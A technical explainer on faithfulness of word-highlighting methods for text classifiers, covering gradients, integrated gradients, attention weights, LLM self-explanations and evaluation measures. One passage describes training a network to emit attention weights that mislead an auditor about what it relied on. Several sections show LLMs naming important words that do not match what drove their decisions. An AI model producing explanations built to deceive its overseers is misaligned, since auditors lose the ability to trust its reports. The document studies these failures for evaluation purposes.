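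### Words as lists of numbers

In *An Explainable Transformer-based Model for Phishing Email Detection*, Uddin and Sarker (2024) trained DistilBERT on about 18,650 emails labelled safe or phishing. DistilBERT turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. Training adjusts these vectors along with the rest of the network, and later layers mix each token's vector with those of the other tokens.

Because the model represents each word as a vector, you can change a word slightly instead of deleting it. For example, you can shrink each of the 768 numbers in the vector for "password" by a tenth and see how the score changes.

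### What a gradient measures

Write *x*ᵢ for the vector of token *i*, and *x*ᵢ₁, *x*ᵢ₂ and so on for the *d* numbers in it. The gradient of the score *f* for that token is a list of slopes, one for each number:

*g*ᵢ = (∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ₁, ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ₂, …, ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ_d)

Each slope is the change in the score per unit of change in one number, for very small changes, with everything else held fixed. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the slopes for every token. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights.

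A highlight needs one number per token, and there are several ways to get it from the slopes. The simplest is the size of the gradient:

*a*ᵢ = √(*g*ᵢ₁² + *g*ᵢ₂² + … + *g*ᵢ_d²)

If a word's vector had only two numbers, with slopes of 3 and −4, the size would be 5. A size is never negative, so it can't show whether the word counted for or against the class. The mean of the slopes, here −0.5, keeps the sign, but opposite slopes cancel, so slopes of 4 and −4 would give a mean of 0.

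Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the number it belongs to and adds up the results:

*a*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ₁*x*ᵢ₁ + *g*ᵢ₂*x*ᵢ₂ + … + *g*ᵢ_d*x*ᵢ_d

With slopes of 3 and −4 and a word vector of (2, 1), the attribution score is (3 × 2) − (4 × 1) = 2. This estimates how far the classifier's score would fall if the vector shrank to zero and the slopes stayed the same. The slopes are constant in a linear rule, so the estimate equals the word's contribution, but they usually change in a network.

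These choices can lead to opposite highlights. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a sentence from a film review that BERT classified as positive or negative. The token "eastwood" had the highest attribution score in the sentence by gradient size and the lowest by gradient times input. A developer checking whether the classifier relied on actors' names couldn't tell from these highlights.

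### When the slope is flat

A gradient can be close to zero for a word that decided the case. Suppose that *x* is the amount of the word "prize" in a message, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and that the spam score is

*f*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(10*x* − 3))

| Amount of "prize" | Score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .05 | .45 |
| .3 | .50 | 2.50 |
| .6 | .95 | .45 |
| 1 | .999 | .009 |

Removing the word lowers the score from .999 to .05, a fall of .95. But at *x* = 1 the gradient is only .009, and gradient times input is also .009. The score is saturated, meaning it is already so close to its maximum that a little more or less of the word hardly changes it.

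Integrated gradients deals with saturation by measuring the slope at many points between a baseline, which stands for missing information, and the actual message. It averages those slopes and multiplies the average by the distance travelled. With baseline vectors *b* and *m* steps, the attribution score of token *i* is

*a*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) · (1/*m*) Σ *g*ᵢ(*b* + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *b*)), for *k* = 1 to *m*

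where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, as in gradient times input. In the example, with a baseline of 0 and ten steps, the attribution score is .93. With more steps it approaches .95, which is the whole fall. In a message with many tokens, the attribution scores together approach the difference between the score of the message and the score of the baseline.

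Taking gradients of the log-odds instead of the probability would also solve the problem in this example, because the log-odds are 10*x* − 3 and their slope is 10 everywhere. It wouldn't help if the flat spot came from earlier in the network. Take the classifiers A and B from the deletion examples, where A needs both "free" and "prize" and B needs either one. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the amounts of the two words, one smooth version of each rule is

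A: *f* = .1 + .7*x*₁*x*₂

B: *f* = .1 + .7(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₂)

When both words are fully present, gradient times input gives each word .7 under A and 0 under B, the same as leave-one-out. Integrated gradients with a baseline of no words gives each word .35 under both, the same as Shapley values. Integrated gradients therefore highlights both words under B, where gradient times input highlights neither, but its highlight doesn't show which rule the classifier follows.

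Saturation distorts tokens' scores more than their ranking. When it comes only from the final conversion to a probability, it shrinks every token's gradient by the same factor, so the order stays the same. This explains why Bastings and colleagues found that choosing probability or log-odds made little difference to the simple gradient methods but changed the results of integrated gradients, which averages gradients over points where the factor differs.

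### The baseline text

Integrated gradients compares the message with a baseline, which someone has to choose. In the one-word example, a baseline of *x* = .5 already scores .88, so "prize" would get only .12. Any token whose vector equals its baseline vector gets 0, however the classifier uses it.

No text is obviously empty of information. Sarpong and Commey's possible baselines include a vector of zeros, the average input, a random training example and a paraphrase of the sentence. Others are the vectors of special tokens that stand for an unknown word, a masked word or the padding at the end of a short text. With a paraphrase as the baseline, the scores explain why the classifier rated one wording higher than another, which may be useful but doesn't explain why it flagged the message. The points between the baseline and the message are also artificial, since a vector halfway between "prize"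 and a mask token usually doesn't belong to any word.

Bastings and colleagues measured how much the baseline matters by inserting an artificial token into some of the texts and training classifiers to rely on it. A good highlighting method should rank that token first. These are the shares of texts in which the token ranked first for BERT, with integrated gradients computed on the log-odds.

| Method | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews | Wikipedia comments (toxic or not) |
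|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | .99 | .99 | .99 |
| Gradient times input | .29 | .59 | .41 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | .29 | .59 | .41 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | .71 | .99 | .69 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | .79 | .28 | .36 |

Changing the baseline from masking to padding raised the share slightly for sentences but cut it by more than two thirds for full reviews. Increasing the steps from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference, so the poor results don't come from a rough calculation. Gradient size did best in every column, even though researchers had often dismissed it as too simple. Taking the mean of the same gradients reduced the share to about .4.

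The ranking of methods doesn't carry over to other networks. Bastings and colleagues also tested an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary. For the LSTM on the Wikipedia comments, gradient times input found the inserted token every time, while gradient size found it in only 37 per cent of texts. So someone who has validated a method on one phishing detector would have to test it again after replacing the network.

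A more ambitious remedy is to train the network on text with missing words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model from Guide Labs that learns by filling in words hidden at random, so it has a learned representation of "no information at this position" to use as a baseline. This removes one source of arbitrariness, but the evidence comes from the model's developers, and this baseline is still only one of several possible comparisons.

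### Attention weights

Attention is a way for a network to combine the vectors of many tokens into one. In a simple classifier, the network computes a relevance score *s*ᵢ for each token and converts these scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

αᵢ = e^*s*ᵢ / (e^*s*₁ + e^*s*₂ + … + e^*s*ₙ)

It then forms the weighted average

*h* = α₁*h*₁ + α₂*h*₂ + … + αₙ*h*ₙ

where *h*ᵢ is the vector of token *i* after earlier layers have processed it. The classifier calculates its score from *h*. The weights look like a ready-made highlight, since there is one for each token, they cost nothing extra, and the network really uses them. For several years, many researchers presented them as explanations.

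Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention weights as explanations, mainly on LSTMs that read each text in both directions. They compared the weights with leave-one-out scores using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that the two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. For film reviews, τ averaged about .30, so the rankings agreed on only about 65 per cent of pairs. When the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, the average was .05 for one class and .14 for the other. Attention agreed only slightly better with gradients than with leave-one-out, while gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed much better with each other.

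Jain and Wallace then changed the weights without changing the rest of the network. In one negative film review, the network gave most of its attention to "waste", and the score was .01, where 0 means negative. They found other weights that emphasized "was" and produced the same score. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of .006. For many texts, they found very different weights that changed the score by no more than .01.

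This can happen because *h*ᵢ also carries information about words other than word *i*. An LSTM may spread the effect of "waste" over the whole sentence before the network computes its attention weights. If the vectors at "waste" and "was" each give log-odds of −4.6, any weighted average of them also gives −4.6, and the score is .01 whatever the weights are. Consistent with this, when Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that doesn't mix neighbouring words before applying attention, the correlation with gradients rose from .37 to about .65 for film reviews.

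There was an exception in hospital notes. When the network recognized that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention weights usually changed the score too, probably because a few words were decisive and occurred nowhere else. Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that gradients and leave-one-out aren't ground truth, and that irrelevant words may lower τ.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with other methods but rejected the argument from alternative weights. The network had learned to compute its weights together with everything else, but Jain and Wallace had replaced them by hand, separately for each text. An average film review in the collection has 179 tokens and the classifier produces one number, so many sets of weights can be expected to lead to the same number. Another possible explanation doesn't make the original one false.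 *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) makes a similar objection, that nobody would have relied on the alternative weights because the network never produces them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed tests that take the training into account. They first forced the network to give every token the same attention weight. On news articles, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell only from .964 to .960, so the weights had hardly mattered. They wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes notes, the score fell from .775 to .706.

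Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word without its neighbours. Arbitrary weights shouldn't help it. On film reviews this classifier scored .863 with equal weights, .888 with weights it learned itself and .905 with the LSTM's weights. They had also trained a second LSTM to make similar predictions with weights as different as possible, and with these weights the simple classifier scored only .700. On notes about anaemia, however, the second LSTM's weights worked as well as the original ones (.932 and .931). So attention weights often carry information about which words are useful for a task, but these results don't show that they identify the words behind a particular decision.

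*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* showed that developers can also train a network to produce attention weights that might mislead an auditor. The objection about weights changed by hand doesn't apply here, because the network produces these weights itself. This risk matters most when the person who supplies the highlight has a reason to hide something, such as a classifier's reliance on a word it shouldn't use.

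Later work treats attention as weak evidence. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), Serrano and Smith found in 2019 that the tokens with the highest weights usually influence the output more than those with the lowest, but that many tokens must be removed before the decision changes. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) adds information about the task to the weights to make them more faithful. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) calls attention-based methods "simple but often unreliable" and describes gradients and deletion as stronger.

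The 2019 experiments used networks with one layer of attention, which gave each token one weight. DistilBERT, which is small by today's standards, has six layers with twelve sets of attention weights each, and every set has a weight for each pair of tokens. Making a heat map means combining these 72 sets into one number per token, and there is no agreed way to do that. Attention weights can still suggest what to investigate, but a highlight based on them alone isn't good evidence of what the classifier relied on.

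### Asking the language model

A large language model can classify a message from an instruction that describes the classes, and it will usually name the important words if asked. This works even through a commercial service that doesn't expose gradients or attention. But the list is also generated text, and the model may produce it by a different process from the one it used to classify the message.

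The basic check is to remove the words the model named and ask it to classify the text again. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, set it up as follows.

1. Ask the model whether a film review is positive, negative, neutral or unknown.
2. In a new session, ask it to list the most important words, such that nobody could determine the sentiment without them.
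3. Replace those words in the review with a placeholder that marks them as redacted.
4. Start another session and repeat the original question about the redacted review.

The explanation passes if the model can no longer classify the review. This final classification needs a fresh session because a model that can see the earlier conversation might change its answer only to fit the request. Madsen and colleagues did not ask for a confidence score because an earlier study had found ChatGPT's scores unreliable.

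They tested five models from 2023 on film reviews and three other tasks, counting only texts the models had first classified correctly. The results depended on the combination of model and task. The largest model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, named words that usually passed the check in two tasks, but not for film reviews. Mistral, with 7 billion, did far better than the others on film reviews. Rewording the request made little difference to Llama 2's results, so poor phrasing probably didn't cause its failures.

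Passing the check doesn't show that every named word mattered. In one example, the model had to decide whether a news report supported the statement that Microsoft's Hotmail had raised its storage to 250MB. It listed "Microsoft", "Hotmail", "storage capacity" and "250MB", but also "Google", "Yahoo" and "Lycos", which the report mentioned only as rivals. With all of these removed, the model answered "unknown" and the explanation passed. The rivals were almost certainly irrelevant, but the check can't detect unnecessary words.

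Passing also doesn't require the model to have any knowledge of its own workings. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model that imitates people well enough, both in classifying and in explaining, would give explanations that agree with its behaviour. In the Hotmail example, the model produced the same list whether they asked which words "you" would need or which words a human would need. Such a list is faithful if people and the model rely on the same words, but it may well leave out an odd cue that the model picked up in training.

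In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) compared words a model named as important with computed ones. They asked two versions of Tulu 2, a model based on Llama 2, whether tweets were positive or negative and which single word was most important. They also used leave-one-out to find the word whose redaction most lowered the probability of the answer. Then they redacted one word or the other and asked again in a separate session. The table shows how often the answer changed in 1,000 tweets.

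| Redacted word | Tulu 2, 7 billion parameters | Tulu 2, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Named by the model | 12.4% | 13.4% |
| Found by leave-one-out | 34.2% | 30.4% |

The comparison favours leave-one-out because it chooses words by the same kind of redaction that the check uses. If there are only two possible answers, no one-word explanation could score higher, since whenever redacting some single word would change the answer, redacting the word that lowers its probability most would change it too. So in about two thirds of the tweets, redacting any single word would leave the answer unchanged, and a model shouldn't be penalised for those. In the rest, the models named a word that would change the answer less than half the time.

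Doi and colleagues then trained the models on 50,000 examples in which the "correct" explanation was the word found by leave-one-out. On other tweets, the share of answers that changed rose from 12.0 to 30.0 per cent for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 25.5 per cent for the larger. Training on the correct classifications alone barely changed the share. The improvement also appeared when the models could name any number of words. But for the smaller model on news articles, the share fell from 24.8 to 19.9 per cent. A model trained this way also only predicts the result of leave-one-out, which could be run directly instead.

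These models are small and old by current standards, and newer ones may explain their own decisions more accurately. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude-4.6 and Llama-3.1 on deciding whether two records describe the same thing. Each model had to list the parts of the records that mattered most to its decision and propose a change to the records that would reverse it. If both answers reflected the same decision process, they should often involve the same parts. The overlap was greatest for Claude-4.6, small for ChatGPT-5 and smallest for Llama-3.1. Changing the instructions didn't consistently increase the overlap.

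Low overlap gives no reason to assume that a more capable model explains its classifications correctly, though it doesn't show which answer was wrong, and matching records is a different task from detecting spam or threats. In the direct evidence from tweets, the words a model names do worse than computed ones. When a language model filters mail, the words it names are best treated as a guess to test by redaction, which takes only one more question in a new session.

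## How often do the highlighted words match what the classifier relied on?

In experiments where researchers knew in advance which words a classifier relied on, highlighting methods found between about a tenth and all of them. Outside such experiments, there is nothing to compare a highlight with. Graham could print the fifteen words his filter used, but a large neural network provides no such list. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) call this lack of a ground truth a fundamental challenge for explaining machine learning.

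Researchers can test highlights in two ways. They can remove words and see whether the classifier's score changes as the highlights imply, which works for any classifier but produces very odd texts. Or they can train a classifier to depend on words they chose themselves, so they know which words should be highlighted.

### Removing the highlighted words, or keeping only them

DeYoung and colleagues introduced the two usual measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, in 2020. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when you remove the highlighted words. Sufficiency is the fall when you keep only those words and remove everything else. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define them in this way, where *f* is the score for the class the classifier chose and *R* is the set of highlighted words:

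comprehensiveness = *f*(message) − *f*(message without *R*)

sufficiency = *f*(message) − *f*(*R* alone)

A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The second name is confusing because a low score means that the words are sufficient, and even specialists mix the two measures up. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) gives the correct formulas but describes the measures the wrong way round, so it is worth checking the formula before comparing published numbers.

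The two invented spam classifiers from the deletion examples show how the measures work. Both score "Claim your free prize today" at .8. A gives that score only when a message contains both "free" and "prize", while B gives it when the message contains at least one of them. Otherwise, both give .1.

| Highlighted words | A: comprehensiveness | A: sufficiency | B: comprehensiveness | B: sufficiency |
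|---|---|---|---|---|
| "free" | .7 | .7 | 0 | 0 |
| "free" and "prize" | .7 | 0 | .7 | 0 |
| "today" | 0 | .7 | 0 | .7 |
| the whole message | .7 | 0 | .7 | 0 |

When only "free" is marked, the two measures contradict each other. A's score collapses when "free" is removed, which is the best possible result, but it also collapses when only "free" is kept, which is the worst. B's score holds up in both tests, so its results are reversed. Both measures are correct, because A needs both "free" and other words to flag the message, while B can flag it from "free" alone or from the other words.

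Highlighting the whole message gets a perfect result on both measures, so a comparison is fair only if the highlights are the same length. Researchers often average the results over several lengths. For example, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of tokens.

Delaunay compared four methods with a random ranking, averaging over highlight lengths from 1 to 50 per cent of the words. These results are for 100 texts and a small language model that judged either whether one sentence follows from another or how urgent a hospital note was. The log-odds version of KernelSHAP is Delaunay's own proposal.

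| Method | Sentence pairs: comprehensiveness | Sentence pairs: sufficiency | Hospital notes: comprehensiveness | Hospital notes: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | .591 | .277 | .433 | .059 |
| LIME | .663 | .289 | .464 | −.022 |
| KernelSHAP | .658 | .260 | .453 | −.065 |
| KernelSHAP on log-odds | .664 | .287 | .446 | −.053 |
| Random ranking | .195 | .528 | .056 | .393 |

Every method did much better than chance, so the highlights were clearly related to the model's decisions. Apart from leave-one-out, the methods scored so closely that a different 100 texts might well have changed their ranking. The negative numbers mean that the model was more confident when given only the top words than when given the whole note, presumably because the other sentences interfered with its prediction.

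A comprehensiveness of .66 means that the model's probability fell by .66 on average when the highlighted words were removed. The size of that fall also depends on how confident the model was to begin with and how it reacts to texts with missing words, so a table of such scores doesn't show what percentage of the highlighted words were correct.

### Texts that nobody would write

If you remove half the words from an e-mail, the remaining text is unlike anything in the training corpus. The classifier's score may fall because the words it relied on are gone, or because it was not trained on text like this. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem.

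Testing the highlighted words on their own can also make a bad highlight look good. Suppose nearly all the very short messages in a training corpus were spam. The classifier might then give a high spam score to any fragment of a few words. Keeping only three random words from a long spam message would leave the score high, so those words would look highly sufficient even though the classifier hadn't relied on them in the full message.

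The problem is harder to notice with LIME and KernelSHAP because they choose words in much the same way as the comprehensiveness test checks them, by deleting words and measuring how the classifier's output changes. If deleting a harmless word happens to disrupt the prediction, these methods give that word a high attribution score, and highlighting it then raises the comprehensiveness score.

Researchers can partly address this problem by comparing each result with the damage from removing random words. In Delaunay's tests of deletion and masking, this comparison suggested that the placeholder itself disrupted the model. It helps show how serious the problem is, but it doesn't correct an individual highlight.

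Another answer is to retrain the classifier, as in ROAR, a procedure Hooker and colleagues published in 2019. Researchers remove the top-ranked features from the training data, train a new model on the rest and measure how far its accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on incomplete inputs, their unfamiliarity no longer causes errors. According to Bastings and colleagues, researchers who applied this idea to LSTMs trained on text found that how well a highlighting method performed depended on the task.

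But a retrained classifier can be just as accurate without a word that the original relied on. If "free" and "prize" usually occur together in spam, a classifier trained without "free" can learn to use "prize" instead. Its accuracy would show that the corpus contains a substitute for "free", not that the original classifier ignored it.

It seems better to train the original classifier on texts with missing words before explaining it. Madsen and colleagues, who built the Guide Labs model that learns from texts with hidden words, make this part of their definition of faithfulness. They require attribution scores to predict the effect of a specified set of changes within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained on changes of that kind. By this definition, deletion tests can show that a highlight is faithful only if the classifier was trained on texts with deletions. The requirement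 is reasonable, though the definition suits the developers' own product.

Bastings and colleagues found some independent support for it when they tested LIME on BERT. They replaced the missing words with either BERT's mask symbol or its symbol for an unknown word. BERT had seen the unknown-word symbol while learning the classification task, but not the mask symbol. LIME did better with the unknown-word symbol in seven of nine tests, equally well in one and slightly worse in one. In one test, the share of correct words rose from .62 to .88. They suggest that LIME did better because BERT was familiar with the symbol, though they didn't test this separately.

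### Planted words

The surest way to know which words a classifier relied on is to decide them in advance. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME this way in 2016. They trained two kinds of simple classifier, a linear rule and a decision tree, on product reviews and limited both to at most ten words per decision. LIME's explanations contained over 90 per cent of the words the classifiers had used. This is a good result, but people don't need LIME for classifiers this simple, because they can see directly which words were used.

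The planted token that Bastings and colleagues used to compare baselines for integrated gradients was part of a similar test for neural networks, in which they planted shortcuts in the training corpus. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training corpus but fails on other messages. They used artificial tokens that occurred nowhere in the original texts and planted three kinds of shortcut:

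- One token: the label is 0 if the text contains one special token and 1 if it contains another.
- A token in context: these tokens determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
- An ordered pair: both tokens are present, and the label depends on which comes first.

To plant an ordered pair, the researchers copied a random text, inserted the two tokens at random places no more than 50 tokens apart, and set the label by the tokens' order, regardless of the text's content. They repeated this until the corpus was 20 per cent larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label. This taught the classifier that one token alone did not indicate the label, and made the tokens less unusual. Real cues can also depend on two tokens together. The rating "3 out of 10" shows that a film review is negative,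 but neither "3" nor "10" does so alone.

The texts were again film-review sentences of about 20 tokens, full film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments, 9 per cent of which were toxic. BERT and an LSTM were trained for each combination of collection and shortcut.

They then checked that the networks had learned the shortcuts. On new texts that all contained the shortcut and were labelled according to it, the networks were right at least 99.7 per cent of the time. Networks trained on the original corpus scored 50 per cent on the same texts, which is chance, so no other words could have revealed the labels. The shortcuts reduced accuracy on ordinary texts by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average, so the networks had also learned the real task.

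The check is less convincing for the token in context because every text in that test contained the third token, so a network that did not use it would also have scored 100 per cent. Training did encourage the network to use it, and one method ranked both tokens at the top almost every time for BERT. This suggests that BERT used both tokens, but the LSTM may not always have done so.

Bastings and colleagues used two measures. Precision is the share of the top *k* tokens that belong to the shortcut, where *k* is the number of tokens in the shortcut:

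precision = average over all texts of (shortcut tokens among the top *k*) / *k*

If a method ranks one of the two tokens first and the other tenth, its precision for that text is 0.5. The other measure, mean rank, is how far down the ranking you have to go, on average, to find every shortcut token. For this text, you have to go down to rank 10.

The table averages their precision results over the three collections. It shows integrated gradients with the baseline that worked best for each network, and LIME with 3,000 versions of each text and the unknown-word symbol.

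| Network and method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient size | .99 | .95 | .99 |
| BERT, gradient times input | .43 | .45 | .43 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | .80 | .57 | .60 |
| BERT, LIME | .99 | .75 | .75 |
| LSTM, gradient size | .77 | .51 | .53 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | .60 | .87 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | .78 | .86 |
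| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | .78 | .77 |

Gradient size was almost perfect for BERT but found only about half of the two-token shortcuts for the LSTM. For the token-in-context shortcut in Wikipedia comments, finding both tokens required going 26 tokens down the LSTM's ranking on average, compared with 2 for BERT. For the LSTM, the method probably ranked one token near the top and the other much lower, so a highlight of five or ten words would usually have shown half of the cue.

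A method that reliably finds one token can still fail when two matter, so testing it only on single tokens can lead people to trust it too much. For the LSTM, gradient times input found the single token every time, but its precision fell to .35 for the token in context in full film reviews.

LIME was the most consistent method, with an average of at least .75 in every case, though it dropped to .59 for the token in context when BERT classified Wikipedia comments. Its precision depended on having enough versions of the text. For the ordered pair in full film reviews, its precision with BERT was .44 with 100 versions, .70 with 1,000 and .71 with 3,000.

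Poor settings can make a method look worse than it is. Bastings and colleagues mention another group's experiment in which highlights found a planted token only 12 to 13 per cent of the time. They attribute the low rate to the group averaging the slopes in each gradient instead of using the gradient's size.

Match rates are probably lower for real classifiers than in these tests. A planted token decides the label every time and has no other meaning, while a word such as "free" is one weak clue among many. The results also come from one trained copy of each network and a single run, so small differences aren't reliable.

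Delaunay's code words in hospital notes are planted cues too. Besides the rule that either of two words made a routine note an emergency, Delaunay used rules that required a single code word, any of three, or both of two. In another version, the instructions mentioned a decoy word that the rule didn't use. Delaunay included only cases where the model followed the rule, which the smallest model did in a third of cases and the larger ones in 88 to 97 per cent. When the rule used a single code word, removing that word cut the probability of "emergency" from about .98 to less than .01, so the models clearly relied on it.

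The table gives the precision for four models together.

| Rule | Cases | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 22 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Either of two | 28 | .71 | .89 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Any of three | 28 | .64 | .57 | 1.00 | .41 |
| Both of two | 26 | 1.00 | .98 | 1.00 | .23 |
| One, with a decoy | 24 | .96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Like leave-one-out, LIME did worse when the note contained a spare code word, and with three interchangeable words it fell behind leave-one-out. KernelSHAP did best, finding every code word under every rule. But the number of cases is small, and the random ranking's jump from 0 to .41 shows how much chance can affect the results.

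### Highlights with nothing behind them

All of these tests included a strong cue. Kamp and colleagues tested what the methods do when there is none. They made up 20-token texts, such as random sequences of full stops and commas, gave them random labels, and trained BERT and a newer relative called ModernBERT on them. Since there was nothing to learn, both networks performed at about chance level. A method that always marks one token should therefore not favour any position or symbol.

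Six methods were biased toward particular tokens or positions, and random noise couldn't explain these biases. Plain gradients, without multiplication by the input, usually had the strongest. For ModernBERT and the full stops and commas, plain gradients pointed to the first token far more often than they should have. Integrated gradients were more even across positions but were biased toward full stops over commas.

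Kamp and colleagues measured each method's preference for particular positions by comparing how often it picked each position against an even spread. The scale runs from 0 for no preference to 1 for the strongest possible. For BERT, plain gradients scored .39, .53 and .44 on the three artificial collections, LIME scored .15, .23 and .24, and integrated gradients scored .15, .11 and .23.

On average, ModernBERT's highlights were no more biased toward particular positions than BERT's, but they were more biased toward particular symbols, so choosing a newer network didn't solve the problem.

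These tendencies may come partly from the networks themselves, because even a network that learns nothing useful may react more strongly to its first token. But if they came only from the networks, every method would show the same tendency for the same network. The methods differed, so some of the effect must come from them.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for every method, because removing tokens hardly changes the score of a network that hasn't learned to use them. These measures correctly showed that no token mattered much, but they couldn't show that plain gradients kept highlighting the same place in the text.

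Kamp and colleagues also tried a real task, recognizing texts that describe causes and effects. They joined three sentences that each contained a causal expression and tested all six orders. If one sentence has the strongest cue, a method should pick that sentence in every order, and therefore pick each position equally often. The networks were almost perfect at the task, and the position preferences were weaker. For BERT, the methods picked the last sentence slightly more often, especially in texts without causal expressions.

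A program that always highlights five words will do so even for a borderline message, where the classifier had little to go on. The less evidence there was, the more the choice of words may depend on how the highlighting method works. Readers can't see this unless the program also shows how far the score falls when the highlighted words are removed.

In both settings, the method that disagreed most with the others also tended to have the strongest preferences. Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that such a method may be less reliable, but the tests with planted shortcuts show that agreement between methods is not a safe guide. For BERT and single review sentences, gradient size found the planted token, while gradient times input, averaged gradients and integrated gradients with a zero baseline usually missed it, so a vote among the four could easily have rejected the right answer.

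### When the measures disagree

The choice of measure can decide which of two highlights scores better. For example, a classifier might give a message .5 if it contains "madam", .8 if it contains both "free" and "prize", .9 if it contains all three words and .1 otherwise. In a message with all three, deleting "free" lowers the score to .5, while deleting "madam" lowers it only to .8, so a measure based on deleting the highlighted word favors "free". A measure based on keeping only the highlighted word favors "madam", which gets .5 on its own, compared with .1 for "free".

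| Highlighted word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "free" | .4 | .8 |
| "madam" | .1 | .4 |

"Free" scores better on comprehensiveness because removing it breaks up the strongest combination, but "madam" scores better on sufficiency because it has a larger effect on its own. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure called infidelity.

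In practice, two measures can rank the same methods differently. In Delaunay's test with sentence pairs, leave-one-out had the lowest comprehensiveness of the four methods. But it scored best on how quickly the model's probability rises as you put words back into an empty text in order of importance, with .790 compared with .774 for KernelSHAP and .746 for LIME.

Infidelity tests the attribution scores themselves, not just which words they pick out. It adds up the scores of the removed words, subtracts the actual fall in the classifier's score, squares the difference and averages it over many removals. The result depends on which removals you include, and each method has a lower error when they resemble the removals it uses to compute its scores. Under classifier A, leave-one-out gives "free" and "prize" .7 each and Shapley values give them .35 each. If you remove only one word at a time,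 leave-one-out has no error and Shapley values have an error of .12. If you also include the removal of both words and weight all three removals equally, the error is .16 for leave-one-out and .08 for Shapley values.

Sarpong and Commey describe a test that checks whether the attribution scores add up to the difference between the message's score and a baseline's score. Some methods, such as Shapley values, always pass. Under A, giving .7 to "today" and nothing to "free" or "prize" would also pass, so passing doesn't show that the right words have high scores.

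Shanklin and colleagues analysed eight measures and found that they test different claims, which explains why there are so many. Some test whether the attribution scores predict changes in the classifier's score. Others test whether the decision depends on the highlighted words, or whether those words are enough to support it. Readers can't tell from a highlight alone which of these claims it is meant to support. Shanklin and colleagues therefore argue that people should choose a measure to suit the purpose of the explanation, rather than treat the measures as more or less accurate readings of one quantity.

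The main example is the letter that American lenders must send to applicants they reject, stating the principal reasons. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a letter with two reasons would list late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either reason in the letter. If one of those two unlisted problems was an error in the applicant's file, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

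The same reasoning applies to a shop whose newsletter keeps ending up in spam folders. Comprehensiveness is the more relevant measure for the shop because it wants to know what to change. A mail administrator who wants to know whether a few words were enough to get a message marked as spam needs sufficiency.

Guo and colleagues are more optimistic and argue that one set of attribution scores can be the best on ten measures at once. But their proof assumes that some set of scores puts the effects of all possible removals in the right order. Such a set may not exist when words can replace one another. For example, a classifier might start at .1, add .2 for "madam", and add .6 if the message contains "free" or "prize" or both. In a message with all three words, removing "madam" lowers the classifier's score by .2 and removing "free" changes nothing, so "madam" must have the higher attribution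 score. But removing "madam" and "prize" lowers the classifier's score by .2, while removing "free" and "prize" lowers it by .6, so "free" must have the higher attribution score, which contradicts the first requirement.

Guo and colleagues also trained a network to produce explanations, and reported that it had the best overall results on the ten measures. Since they used those measures to select its training examples, the results don't show whether its explanations are better in any other sense.

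### The same method on another classifier

No method performed best on every classifier in these experiments. The results are most consistent in the easiest case, when one word decides the outcome. LIME finds that word almost every time in both planted tests, as do leave-one-out and KernelSHAP in Delaunay's. Gradient methods can fail even in this case, depending on the network and on how each word's gradients are combined into one number. Across the studies, results get worse when the outcome depends on several words together, though different methods fail on different combinations.

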